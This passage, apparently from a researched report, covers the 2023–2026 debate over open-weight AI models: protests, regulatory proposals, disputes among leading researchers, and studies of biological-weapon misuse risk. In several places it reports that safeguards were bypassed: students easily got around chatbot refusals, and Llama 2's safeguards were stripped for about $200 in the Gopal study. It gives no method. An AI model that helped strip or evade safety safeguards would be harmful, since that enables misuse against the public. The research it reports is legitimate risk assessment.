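Neither man gave the senators a way to judge who was right. Harris showed that someone could get around Llama 2's safeguards, but he did not report that an expert had checked the recipe, and a recipe can sound detailed and still fail. In July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Senate that current AI tools could supply some steps towards a biological weapon only incompletely and unreliably. Anthropic's models were stronger than Llama 2, so Llama 2 probably could not do much better.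 Zuckerberg replied with an argument about marginal risk but did not compare the videos with the model. Researchers have since tried to measure the difference with controlled studies.

### The protest in San Francisco

Holly Elmore, who had recently left a job at a think tank, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. She said in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that 25 people came. In her announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), she asked Meta to stop releasing weights, take AI risks seriously and take responsibility for the harm its models caused. In a press release printed in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), she added that governments should regulate AI like medicines or aircraft, requiring developers to show it was safe before release. That amounts to licensing,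 and it would apply to closed models too.

Some of the strongest objections came from people who shared Elmore's fears. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, disputed the announcement's claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". He wrote that existing models were far less dangerous than the systems safety researchers worried about, and that he expected the Llama releases so far to be "net positive by a significant margin". He warned that if advocates raised false alarms now, policymakers would have reason to ignore them in five or ten years. Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that future releases would be worse.

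Ngo, an OpenAI employee, defended Meta's releases, which does not fit the idea that closed labs and activists were running a joint campaign. But he was writing for himself on a forum, so his comments are weak evidence of OpenAI's policy.

The announcement also accused Meta of free-riding on the open-source community, since Llama did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Ngo thought this disingenuous, because the protesters wanted Meta to be even less open. Elmore came to think the accusation was too confusing for a protest and removed it. She later told the YouTuber Rob Miles that the message had been harder to convey than she expected (Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob, 2023, *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*). Miles, who had attended, said his sign read only "Careful Now" because he was unsure what else he could fully endorse that would fit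 on a sign.

Another commenter asked why the protesters had picked Meta when three other companies were trying harder to build superhuman AI. Part of the answer is that Elmore wanted an indefinite, worldwide pause on training more powerful models, which would have hurt OpenAI and Anthropic at least as much as Meta. She also planned to hold her next company protest at OpenAI.

### What the nonprofits put in writing

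By the end of 2023, safety advocates were often telling worried users of open-weight models that nobody wanted to ban the models they already used, only a few future ones. In January 2024 a blogger writing as 1a3orn challenged this in *Many AI Safety Orgs Have Tried to Criminalize Currently-Existing Open-Source AI*, a survey of proposals that would have restricted models already in wide use.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, sent proposed rules to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy. The rules defined an AI system as "powerful" if it exceeded any one of several limits, including 10²³ FLOP of training computation, 80 billion parameters, and a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to medicine. The center said its proposals would affect only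 a small fraction of AI development.

A common rule of thumb for checking the computation figure is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text, and then by six. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens, which gives about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the limit. The figure for the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA is about 5 × 10²³. So 1a3orn was right that the rules would have covered both. The definition of a powerful system did not itself prohibit anything, so 1a3orn's further conclusion, that the rules would have banned open release, rests on 1a3orn's reading of the duties attached to such systems.

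The Future Society, a think tank that advises governments in Europe and the United States, put models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP in a middle category, along with those scoring 68 to 88 per cent on MMLU. Their developers would have to monitor them continuously and be able to withdraw them after release. No one who has published a model's weights can do either. This case is stronger than the first because the think tank evidently had open weights in mind. Its paper also criticised Meta's release of Llama by name.

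Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, wrote of Llama 2, "We need government action on this asap." PauseAI, an international protest group, suggested requiring approval for training runs above a certain size and gave one billion parameters as an example, a threshold that would have included even the full GPT-2.

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobbying group unrelated to the Center for AI Safety, first proposed rules that would have placed Llama 2 under a new regulator. By January 2024 it was describing a narrower plan, which would have barred developers from publishing the weights of models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or scoring above 85 per cent on MMLU. The computation limit would have covered Falcon 180B, from the United Arab Emirates, though American law probably could not have stopped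 that release. 1a3orn objected that the MMLU limit would keep open models permanently below GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 passed 85 per cent in July 2024, so the limit would have begun to restrict releases within months.

| Proposal | What brought a model under it | Open-weight models that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³ FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | LLaMA 65B, Llama 2 70B, Falcon 180B |
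| The Future Society | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or 68% to 88% on MMLU | The same three |
| PauseAI | About 1 billion parameters | Nearly all, including GPT-2 |
| Center for AI Policy, by January 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85% on MMLU | Falcon 180B |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 bill, testing duty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Falcon 180B, Llama 3 70B |

MMLU was a poor choice for any of these rules because a model that does well on law and history exams is not necessarily better at helping someone make a weapon. Training computation has a similar weakness, although a regulator can at least estimate it before training begins.

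### The model bill and the Gladstone report

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy announced a complete draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed it clause by clause in *RTFB* (2024). He supported most of the bill's main ideas, so he had no reason to exaggerate its severity.

The bill sorted AI systems by how dangerous they might be. A model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP was "low-concern" and faced no restrictions. Llama 2 would have narrowly qualified. Above that figure, developers would have to register their training plans and test the model every month. If it scored 80 per cent on any of a set of benchmarks, it would become "high-concern" and they would have to stop training. They would then need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. Meta released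 Llama 3 nine days after the announcement. By the same rule of thumb, its 70-billion-parameter version took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a model like it would have needed registration and monthly tests.

The bill did not formally ban open-weight models at the high-concern level. It directed officials to consider the benefits of open development and to make no automatic decisions, and it exempted open-source developers from the application fee. But officials would have decided whether to grant a deployment permit partly by whether the developer could trace the model's use, shut it down and prevent risky modifications. Mowshowitz found that an open-weight model would completely fail five of the eight original criteria. He concluded that releasing one at this level would have to be illegal in practice, and thought this was right if the model was truly dangerous.

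1a3orn was largely right about this bill's effect, and even the word "criminalize" fits. Training a model after officials had refused a permit would have been a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. The bill would also have made developers strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless, and open release would not have been a defence. But it exempted existing systems from the permit rules, so nobody would have gone to prison for having a copy of Llama 2.

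The bill included a safeguard against regulatory capture but also a provision that might encourage it. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading lab in the previous three years, a restriction that a closed lab hoping to influence the agency would be unlikely to want. But the agency would also consider an applicant's resources and reputation, which Mowshowitz feared could keep out newcomers.

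According to the Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the bill matched one part of a plan by Gladstone AI, a small American company. Gladstone wrote its 284-page report for the US State Department after consulting officials, nonprofits and AI labs. The report, published in March 2024, urged Congress to outlaw training above a certain amount of computation and suggested setting the limit just above what GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had needed. No existing open-weight model came near that limit. Gladstone also wanted developers to get permission for models above a lower threshold, and said Congress should urgently consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models.

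That last idea is the closest match in these documents to what the accusers describe. But the limit on training would have stopped OpenAI and Google from building successors to their best models, so a closed lab that used it to gain an advantage would have seriously held back its own work.

### How the organisations answered

The usual reply was that the danger would come from future systems. When the NTIA asked for views on open weights, MIRI (2024) said that current AI systems were probably not capable enough to pose the catastrophic risks it worried about, but that many experts expected much more capable ones. This is consistent with wanting rules early, but it does not explain why other groups set limits low enough to include Llama 2.

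The Center for AI Policy pointed out that its bill gave the new agency full power to change the technical thresholds, so defenders of the low limits could say that a regulator would adjust them. But Mowshowitz noticed that the bill's yearly review covered whether the thresholds for high-concern systems were adequate, not whether they were still necessary. Developers therefore had little assurance that the limits would rise as people learned that a class of model was harmless.

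The Center for AI Policy revised its plan in *Model Legislation* (2025), which had officials rely on independent private audits when granting permits. The revised plan kept the permits, hardware monitoring, changes to liability law and emergency powers.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, focused more on liability. It recommended strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems and a presumption of negligence for somewhat less capable ones. Open developers could still publish under these rules, but they would be answerable for what others did with models they could no longer control. The institute also wanted AI export controls to cover published weights, which would restrict open release much more directly.

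1a3orn, who took safety seriously, objected in the survey that open models had become vital for safety research and that the proposals would have helped create a corporate monopoly. Some people who feared extinction agreed. They reasoned that if the greatest danger comes from rich companies training the most advanced models, removing their free competitors gives those companies more money to do it. Defenders of restriction can answer that published weights will eventually give the same capabilities to people who accept no limits.

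### Money and staff

These organisations were legally independent of the closed labs but shared some donors and social circles with them. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the Center for AI Safety, gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Elon Musk's company xAI. He gave up AI company shares worth about $20 million after critics called them a conflict of interest. Ladish had previously worked on security at Anthropic.

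Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, so some of the money behind criticism of Meta came from Meta. A grantmaker who planned to join Elmore's protest acknowledged this and said he wanted to counteract any bias it gave him.

Elmore thought the ties had made safety people too gentle with the closed labs. She told The Inside View that it was as if climate activists and oil executives "hung out together and dated and went to parties together". She thought OpenAI and its rivals had absorbed many of the people who might otherwise have opposed them. This influence, unlike the kind the accusers usually describe, would lead a movement to spare the closed labs, and it might help explain why the first company protest was at Meta. But none of these connections shows that a lab wrote or ordered a proposal, and several proposals would have halted the labs' own work.

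### Where the groups stand now

The protests have since turned towards the closed labs. In March 2026 nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). They wanted each company to stop advanced development unless all the leading labs agreed to pause together. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a London march the same year that went past OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as Meta.

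Much of the current policy work focuses on the most advanced developers, whether or not they release their weights. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington advocacy group, published a framework that focuses on those developers' safety practices. It also criticises how the Trump administration has been holding up model releases on unspecified criteria. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published plans for federal legislation too, so lawmakers are now hearing from both independent groups and the labs.

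In August 2026, Scott Alexander, who had argued against OpenAI's openness in 2015, wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" and that he knew of none that had made open weights the centre of its activism. He said a few had proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but they regarded this as collateral damage. He thought advocates should admit such damage openly.

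Alexander has also changed part of his earlier argument. In 2015 he assumed that AI would consist of algorithms, so anyone who obtained them could become a leading developer. But people can download and use a model's weights without the computing power to build a better model. He now thinks a takeover by an open-weight system is a limited threat as long as the best closed models stay about six months ahead. He worries more about misuse, but he expects governments to react after the first serious attack and thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up goodwill and fail.

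Alexander's neutrality about banning open weights now may not reassure their supporters much, because he expects that open weights probably won't last and that a disaster will lead to a ban even if he doesn't push for one. He says he would be shocked if supporters proved him wrong, but he thinks they deserve the chance to try.

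## What did the leading researchers say to each other in late 2023?

In late October 2023, as governments prepared to act on AI safety, several of the best-known AI scientists argued publicly over whether talk of human extinction was helping large companies get rid of open-source competitors. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Two days later, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun feared that such efforts would lead to rules that shut out open models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, thought the danger was real and wanted governments to prepare for it.

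### LeCun names three executives

On 29 October, the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, on X for "arguments rather than acronyms" and said that nobody could refute the case for extinction risk with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun responded to the accusation of lobbying by saying that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting regulatory capture. DailyAI reproduced both posts, and a forum thread called *Regulate Us!* includes LeCun's in full.

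LeCun's post to Tegmark is mostly about what would happen if open models disappeared. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, and that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". He expected people to get most of their information from AI systems. A few companies from the American West Coast and China would then control everyone's "digital diet", which would harm democracy and cultural diversity. He thought only an open system, to which people everywhere could contribute as they do to Wikipedia, could reflect all of human knowledge.

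This argument works even if the three executives were sincere, because honest people can also end up with too much power. But it depends on open models keeping power dispersed, and the later evidence on that is mixed. Governments did not regulate open models out of existence, yet by 2026 three providers handled most of American enterprises' API use. That share excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, and those models also give API customers an alternative.

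LeCun named three men he said were lobbying, but he cited no meeting, draft law or written submission, and he did not say what they had asked for. He could have mentioned that one of them, Altman, had endorsed a new AI agency before a Senate subcommittee in May.

He also had weak support for calling Tegmark, Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions" among academics. In May hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures had signed a Center for AI Safety statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio were the lead signatories, followed by Altman and the heads of other top labs. The signatures show that many more than four academics were worried, though not what most academics thought.

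Two days after his post, LeCun joked that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". He then took back the implication that the others were lying. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* quotes him as writing that lying was "a big word that I haven't used" and that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried". He thought they were wrong, and that a superiority complex led them to trust themselves with AI but not the public. So in 2023 LeCun's considered charge was regulatory capture, and he did not claim that the warnings were all insincere. On 1 November he also said that he was content for governments to regulate products, such as driving assistance, but opposed rules on research and development, especially "arbitrary limits on computation levels".

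### What Ng claimed

The *Australian Financial Review* published John Davidson's interview with Ng on 30 October. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and had taught Altman at Stanford. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) summarised the interview as accusing Big Tech of lying, but the full sentences it quotes from Ng do not contain that word.

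Andrew Ng made three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. He said some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". He said this was why they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", a fear he called "a weapon for lobbyists". He also said requiring licences for AI would "crush innovation", as SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported.

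The companies plausibly disliked the competition. A memo attributed to a Google researcher and leaked in May 2023 warned that open-source developers had been "quietly eating our lunch", according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. OpenAI's executives had been worrying privately about Stability AI since 2022, though their messages were not public when Ng spoke.

Ng gave much less support for the claim that the companies were creating fear for this reason. He didn't name any company or describe any lobbying. If he meant that companies had invented the fear, the timing is evidence against him, because Nick Bostrom and Scott Alexander had described the danger years earlier. If he meant that companies were amplifying a fear others already had, he may have been right, since the heads of the three leading closed labs had all signed the May statement. But the large technology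 companies differed on this. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that summer that he wasn't worried about AGI arriving.

The claim about licensing is a forecast, so its truth doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Ng explained his reasoning that December in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, where he compared an AI model to an electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a two-horsepower one, but governments regulate the medical devices and weapons that contain motors, not the motors themselves. He wanted them to regulate AI applications in the same way, with stricter rules for applications that reach more people.

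Ng's scheme works well for a hospital's diagnostic software, where a company is responsible for the product, but less well for the misuse that worries critics of open weights. A criminal who downloads a model to break into a hospital's computers has no product for a regulator to inspect. The scheme would also have put most of the burden on the largest platforms and spared young companies like those that Ng's investment firm, AI Fund, helps start.

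Ng was more careful in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published the same week in his newsletter, The Batch. He did not doubt that many worried people were sincere, and he accused "some lobbyists" rather than companies, adding that only some of the lobbyists' employers disliked open source. He also wrote that fear could earn individuals speaking fees and help nonprofits raise money. Almost anyone who speaks publicly about AI gains attention, including Ng and LeCun, so such incentives do little to distinguish honest warnings from dishonest ones.

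Two weeks after the interview, Ng wrote in The Batch's *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that the senior American officials he had met mostly dismissed the idea of extinction. They worried about disinformation, and one faction wanted to slow open source down to keep it from America's adversaries. This undercut the interview, because if he read them correctly, fear of extinction was of little use to lobbyists in Washington. It may have had more effect in Brussels, where he thought officials took it more seriously.

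### Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio answer

Hassabis told CNBC on 31 October that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*.

Hassabis listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the difficulty of controlling very capable systems. He called misuse a question about the "proliferation" of AI systems and access to them, so open release was at least close to his concerns. CNBC noted that DeepMind was closely advising the British government before the summit. LeCun's charge depended on whether that advice included asking for curbs on rivals, and in the remarks CNBC published, Hassabis did not say what the advice was.

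Hinton replied to Ng on X that his departure from Google did not fit the "conspiracy theory," because he had left "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." He also mocked the case for openness by proposing to open-source nuclear weapons, arguing that the good side would always have bigger ones.

Hinton's resignation is good evidence that the fear did not come only from companies with something to sell, but it shows little about how companies used the fear. LeCun made this point the same day, telling Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" businesses that wanted to ban open models, as Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported. LeCun could therefore accept that Hinton was honest and still make the accusation. But this also means that scientists' sincerity can't count against the accusation, however many of them are sincere,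 so the only way to test it is to look at what the companies asked for.

Bengio answered on 2 November. He said in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) that LeCun could not know that AI posed no such threat, because "nobody knows". But he agreed with part of LeCun's complaint, calling the concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk, and he urged governments to listen to independent voices as well as technology companies. A week earlier, he, Hinton and 22 other experts had published a policy paper asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would have been expensive for the closed labs.

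Ng and Bengio disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Ng complained that the arguments that AI could cause extinction amounted to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. In his Senate statement, he estimated the probability of one scenario. He gave a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, a 1 in 100 chance that other AI systems would fail to catch it, and a 1 in 100 chance that it would gain the means. Multiplied, these give 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng said the calculation was only an illustration. It covers only one route to disaster, and if each guess were ten times higher, the result would be 1 in 10,000.

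He also quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how people overestimate the risk of vivid, unlikely disasters. Kahneman had himself co-written Hinton and Bengio's paper, which warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

### The Mozilla statement

The same week, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter in favour of openness, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It is milder than what Ng or LeCun said, accuses no company of lying or lobbying, and does not mention extinction. The statement accepts that criminals can abuse open models, but argues that they can abuse proprietary ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It calls the idea that only proprietary control can protect us from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warns that hasty regulation can concentrate power.

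Bengio could have agreed with much of this, since he also feared concentrated power. The signatories said they held different views on how to manage and release open-source AI, so the letter does not settle whether a very dangerous model should stay closed.

The page names 82 of the 1,821 signatories. Nine of the 82, including Ng and LeCun, came from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Ng's AI Fund, which all had a stake in open models or in startups that use them. Many others had no such stake, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist Maria Ressa, and Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who study the harm that AI systems do. Aaron Gokaslan, who had rebuilt GPT-2 as a student, also signed. Like Hinton's resignation, these signatures show that some people held their views for reasons other than profit.

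One signatory, Cédric O, drew the same suspicion that LeCun had directed at the closed labs. O, a former French minister, had gone to work with Mistral, a French company that released open-weight models. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that O had arguably reversed his position on regulation, but offered no proof that the job had changed O's mind. Marcus wanted strict European rules so that large technology companies would not "run the world", while LeCun expected strict rules to produce that outcome.

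### LeCun's and Ng's own interests

Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) remarked in June that LeCun's views suited Meta, which was giving its models away. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* answered that a scientist of his standing could choose his employer, and that he may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. LeCun later gave this some support when he said that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to release Llama 2 and that he had argued vehemently for it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. That is his own account, but it fits what he did after he left the company.

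### Where they stand in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has kept making the same argument in harsher terms. While still at Meta, he wrote that Amodei, who warned of disaster while building advanced AI, was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or deluded about his own superiority, The Decoder reported. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a cyberattack that Chinese state hackers had largely automated with its closed models. LeCun accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Because the attackers used closed models, the report is an odd basis for a case against open ones.

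At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, after leaving Meta, he said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". The same year he told a United Nations audience that people had greatly overstated the dangers of AI (transcribed by Belshaw, 2026, in *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He was promoting Project Tapestry, in which countries and companies would train a shared open model without handing over their data. He held this position even after leaving Meta, which is some evidence that he is sincere, although he still has projects that would benefit if governments agreed with him.

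Ng has become more cautious about motives. A year after the interview, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he repeated that companies training large models had pushed to burden open competitors, but wrote that any one person's motives "are hard to guess" and that he preferred to argue about policies. By June 2026 he was more concerned with who could cut off access. The Batch's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* criticised both the American government and Anthropic for restricting what others could do with the most advanced models.

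Hinton and Bengio have not changed their minds. Fortune reported in 2025 that Hinton still put the chance of AI wiping out humanity after superintelligence is developed at 10 to 20 per cent. Bengio told Fortune (2025) that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He has founded LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding that is trying to build safer AI. He still sells no closed model, though LawZero needs donors who take the danger seriously.

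The executives' requests are easier to examine now than in 2023. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test the most advanced models before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that such a process would be much harder for startups and open-source developers than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open weights that month, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", which contradicts what LeCun had said in Paris.

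## How good is the evidence that open weights add to catastrophic risk?

Tristan Harris and Mark Zuckerberg disagreed at the 2023 Senate forum about whether Llama 2 could teach people more about anthrax than YouTube could, but nobody had measured the difference. The studies that advocates cited that year couldn't settle the question because they had no comparison group working without AI. In better experiments since then, AI has helped novices a great deal with biology questions at a computer, but much less, if at all, in a laboratory. The evidence on hacking has become much stronger. The best open-weight models can now do what the best closed models could do about six months earlier, though people still dispute how much harm this adds.

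### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of marginal risk, which is the risk that open models add compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. In the simplest case, it can be measured by subtraction. Suppose that 12 of 20 people with a chatbot work out how to do something dangerous, and that 11 of 20 people with only a search engine do too. The chatbot has then helped about one person in twenty. A study that gives everybody a chatbot can report only the 12, which sounds alarming but doesn't show how much the chatbot added.

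The framework has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. The second step is to describe how much of this risk exists without open models, and the third is to describe how society already defends against it. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The fifth is to ask how easily people could defend against any added risk, perhaps with the same models. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions.

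Most experiments compare AI models only with web search, which shows whether AI helps an attacker at all. Even a clear finding that it does would not by itself justify treating open models differently. Testing whether releasing the weights makes things worse requires comparing open models with closed ones, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people get around their safeguards too.

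Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study's conclusion about the danger may still be correct. In early 2024, they thought open models added little risk when used to search automatically for software flaws, but a lot when used to make fake sexual images of real people, which already had victims.

The 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, which all favour open release. The test they proposed is still fair, because a closed lab could use it to prove its case. They acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, and that they left out scenarios in which AI itself takes over.

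### Two exercises at MIT

Much of the 2023 argument about biological weapons relied on two papers from the group of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The first was *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students without scientific training, in three groups of three or four, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might try to obtain them. They seldom refused, and the students easily got around most refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified pandemic agents, chatbots would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

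An hour-long exercise with about ten people is weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and said that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. No group worked without chatbots for comparison. The students also relied largely on closed models, including GPT-4, so any warning applies at least as much to closed models as to open ones.

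Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to pretend to be bioterrorists seeking the 1918 influenza virus. The team chose that virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its relatives, so it would probably not spread. Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, one with Meta's safeguards and one without.

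The participants had to say openly that they intended to kill people. Even Llama 2 could detect requests this blatant, so the setup was meant to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. The ordinary version almost always refused, while the version with its safeguards removed almost always tried to help. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with millions to train the model.

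In the one to three hours available, nobody obtained all the information needed, though one person came close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would enable more people to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards were. They proposed making developers liable for catastrophes caused using weights they had published.

The experiment was good evidence that safeguards on open weights are easy to remove. It could not show that removing them mattered, because no comparison group was limited to the internet. The team had compiled its checklist of necessary information from public sources, so a skilled person could have found all of it without Llama 2. The study did not test the more important question of whether a beginner could have done the same.

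### "Propaganda or Science"

The blogger 1a3orn made these objections in *Propaganda or Science*, posted in early November 2023, just after the Bletchley summit. He followed up every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI that argued some future models would be too dangerous to release openly.

1a3orn wanted evidence on whether an attacker could easily replace the chatbot with a search engine or a textbook, and on whether missing information was what stopped people from making biological weapons. If the difficulty lies mostly in equipment, materials and practice, a better source of information changes little. 1a3orn found no useful experiment on either question. Several citations led back to the classroom exercise, and the best of the rest were statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could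 not see. 1a3orn also said that the argument about making information easier to find would have justified banning Google.

A co-author of the paper by Gopal and colleagues replied in the comments. The team had discussed an internet-only group beforehand and decided against it, and the co-author agreed that including one would have made the study considerably more rigorous. The co-author also agreed that the paper did not establish that existing open models significantly increased the risk, but stood by its main claim, which was about future models. The co-author argued that a chatbot is useful because it works like a cheap expert tutor who can explain why an experiment failed, and asked whether people who thought this would not help terrorists would also bet that AI would have almost no effect on ordinary biology within ten years.

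That was a good question, and by now such a bet would look foolish. But 1a3orn had a good answer about openness in particular, which was that most questions a struggling beginner would ask a tutor are innocent, and a closed model will answer them too. Keeping the weights private would not remove a danger that comes from innocent questions.

Other commenters objected that nobody was making the claim 1a3orn attacked, since the policy paper said in a footnote that it did not consider existing models too risky. Another replied that one of Gopal's co-authors had said that same week that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. The proposals to regulate models of Llama 2's size also suggest that not everyone was talking only about future models.

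The harshest part of the post was about money. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where several of the MIT authors worked, at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had cited the classroom exercise. 1a3orn suggested that the funder had either sincerely wanted to know the answer and got badly designed studies, or had paid for studies to cite in support of a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might be somewhere in between.

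A commenter who had spent 18 months at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy doubted that Open Philanthropy had asked for this work, because grantees generally chose their own projects. 1a3orn cited a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded, for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. The grants are documented, but there is no evidence that Open Philanthropy ordered a conclusion, and the studies' flaws are evident regardless of who funded them.

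### The first controlled studies

In January 2024 two organisations published studies that made the missing comparison, between people with a chatbot and people with only the internet. One was *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Twelve teams of about three people planned a fictional biological attack, and each person could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored the plans for feasibility. The scores showed no statistically significant difference between the groups, and none of the plans was workable.

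OpenAI's study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students. Within each group, OpenAI randomly gave some people only the internet and others the internet plus GPT-4. The experts used a version without the usual safeguards. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness scores were higher by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons.

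These results leave open the possibility that chatbots help, though people often summarised them as proof that they don't. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A small study can miss that standard even when the effect is real, because a few unusually good or bad participants can shift the average. With 25 experts in each group, OpenAI could easily have missed a modest benefit, and RAND had even fewer teams to compare. GPT-4 probably did not turn incompetent planners into competent ones, but it might have helped experts somewhat.

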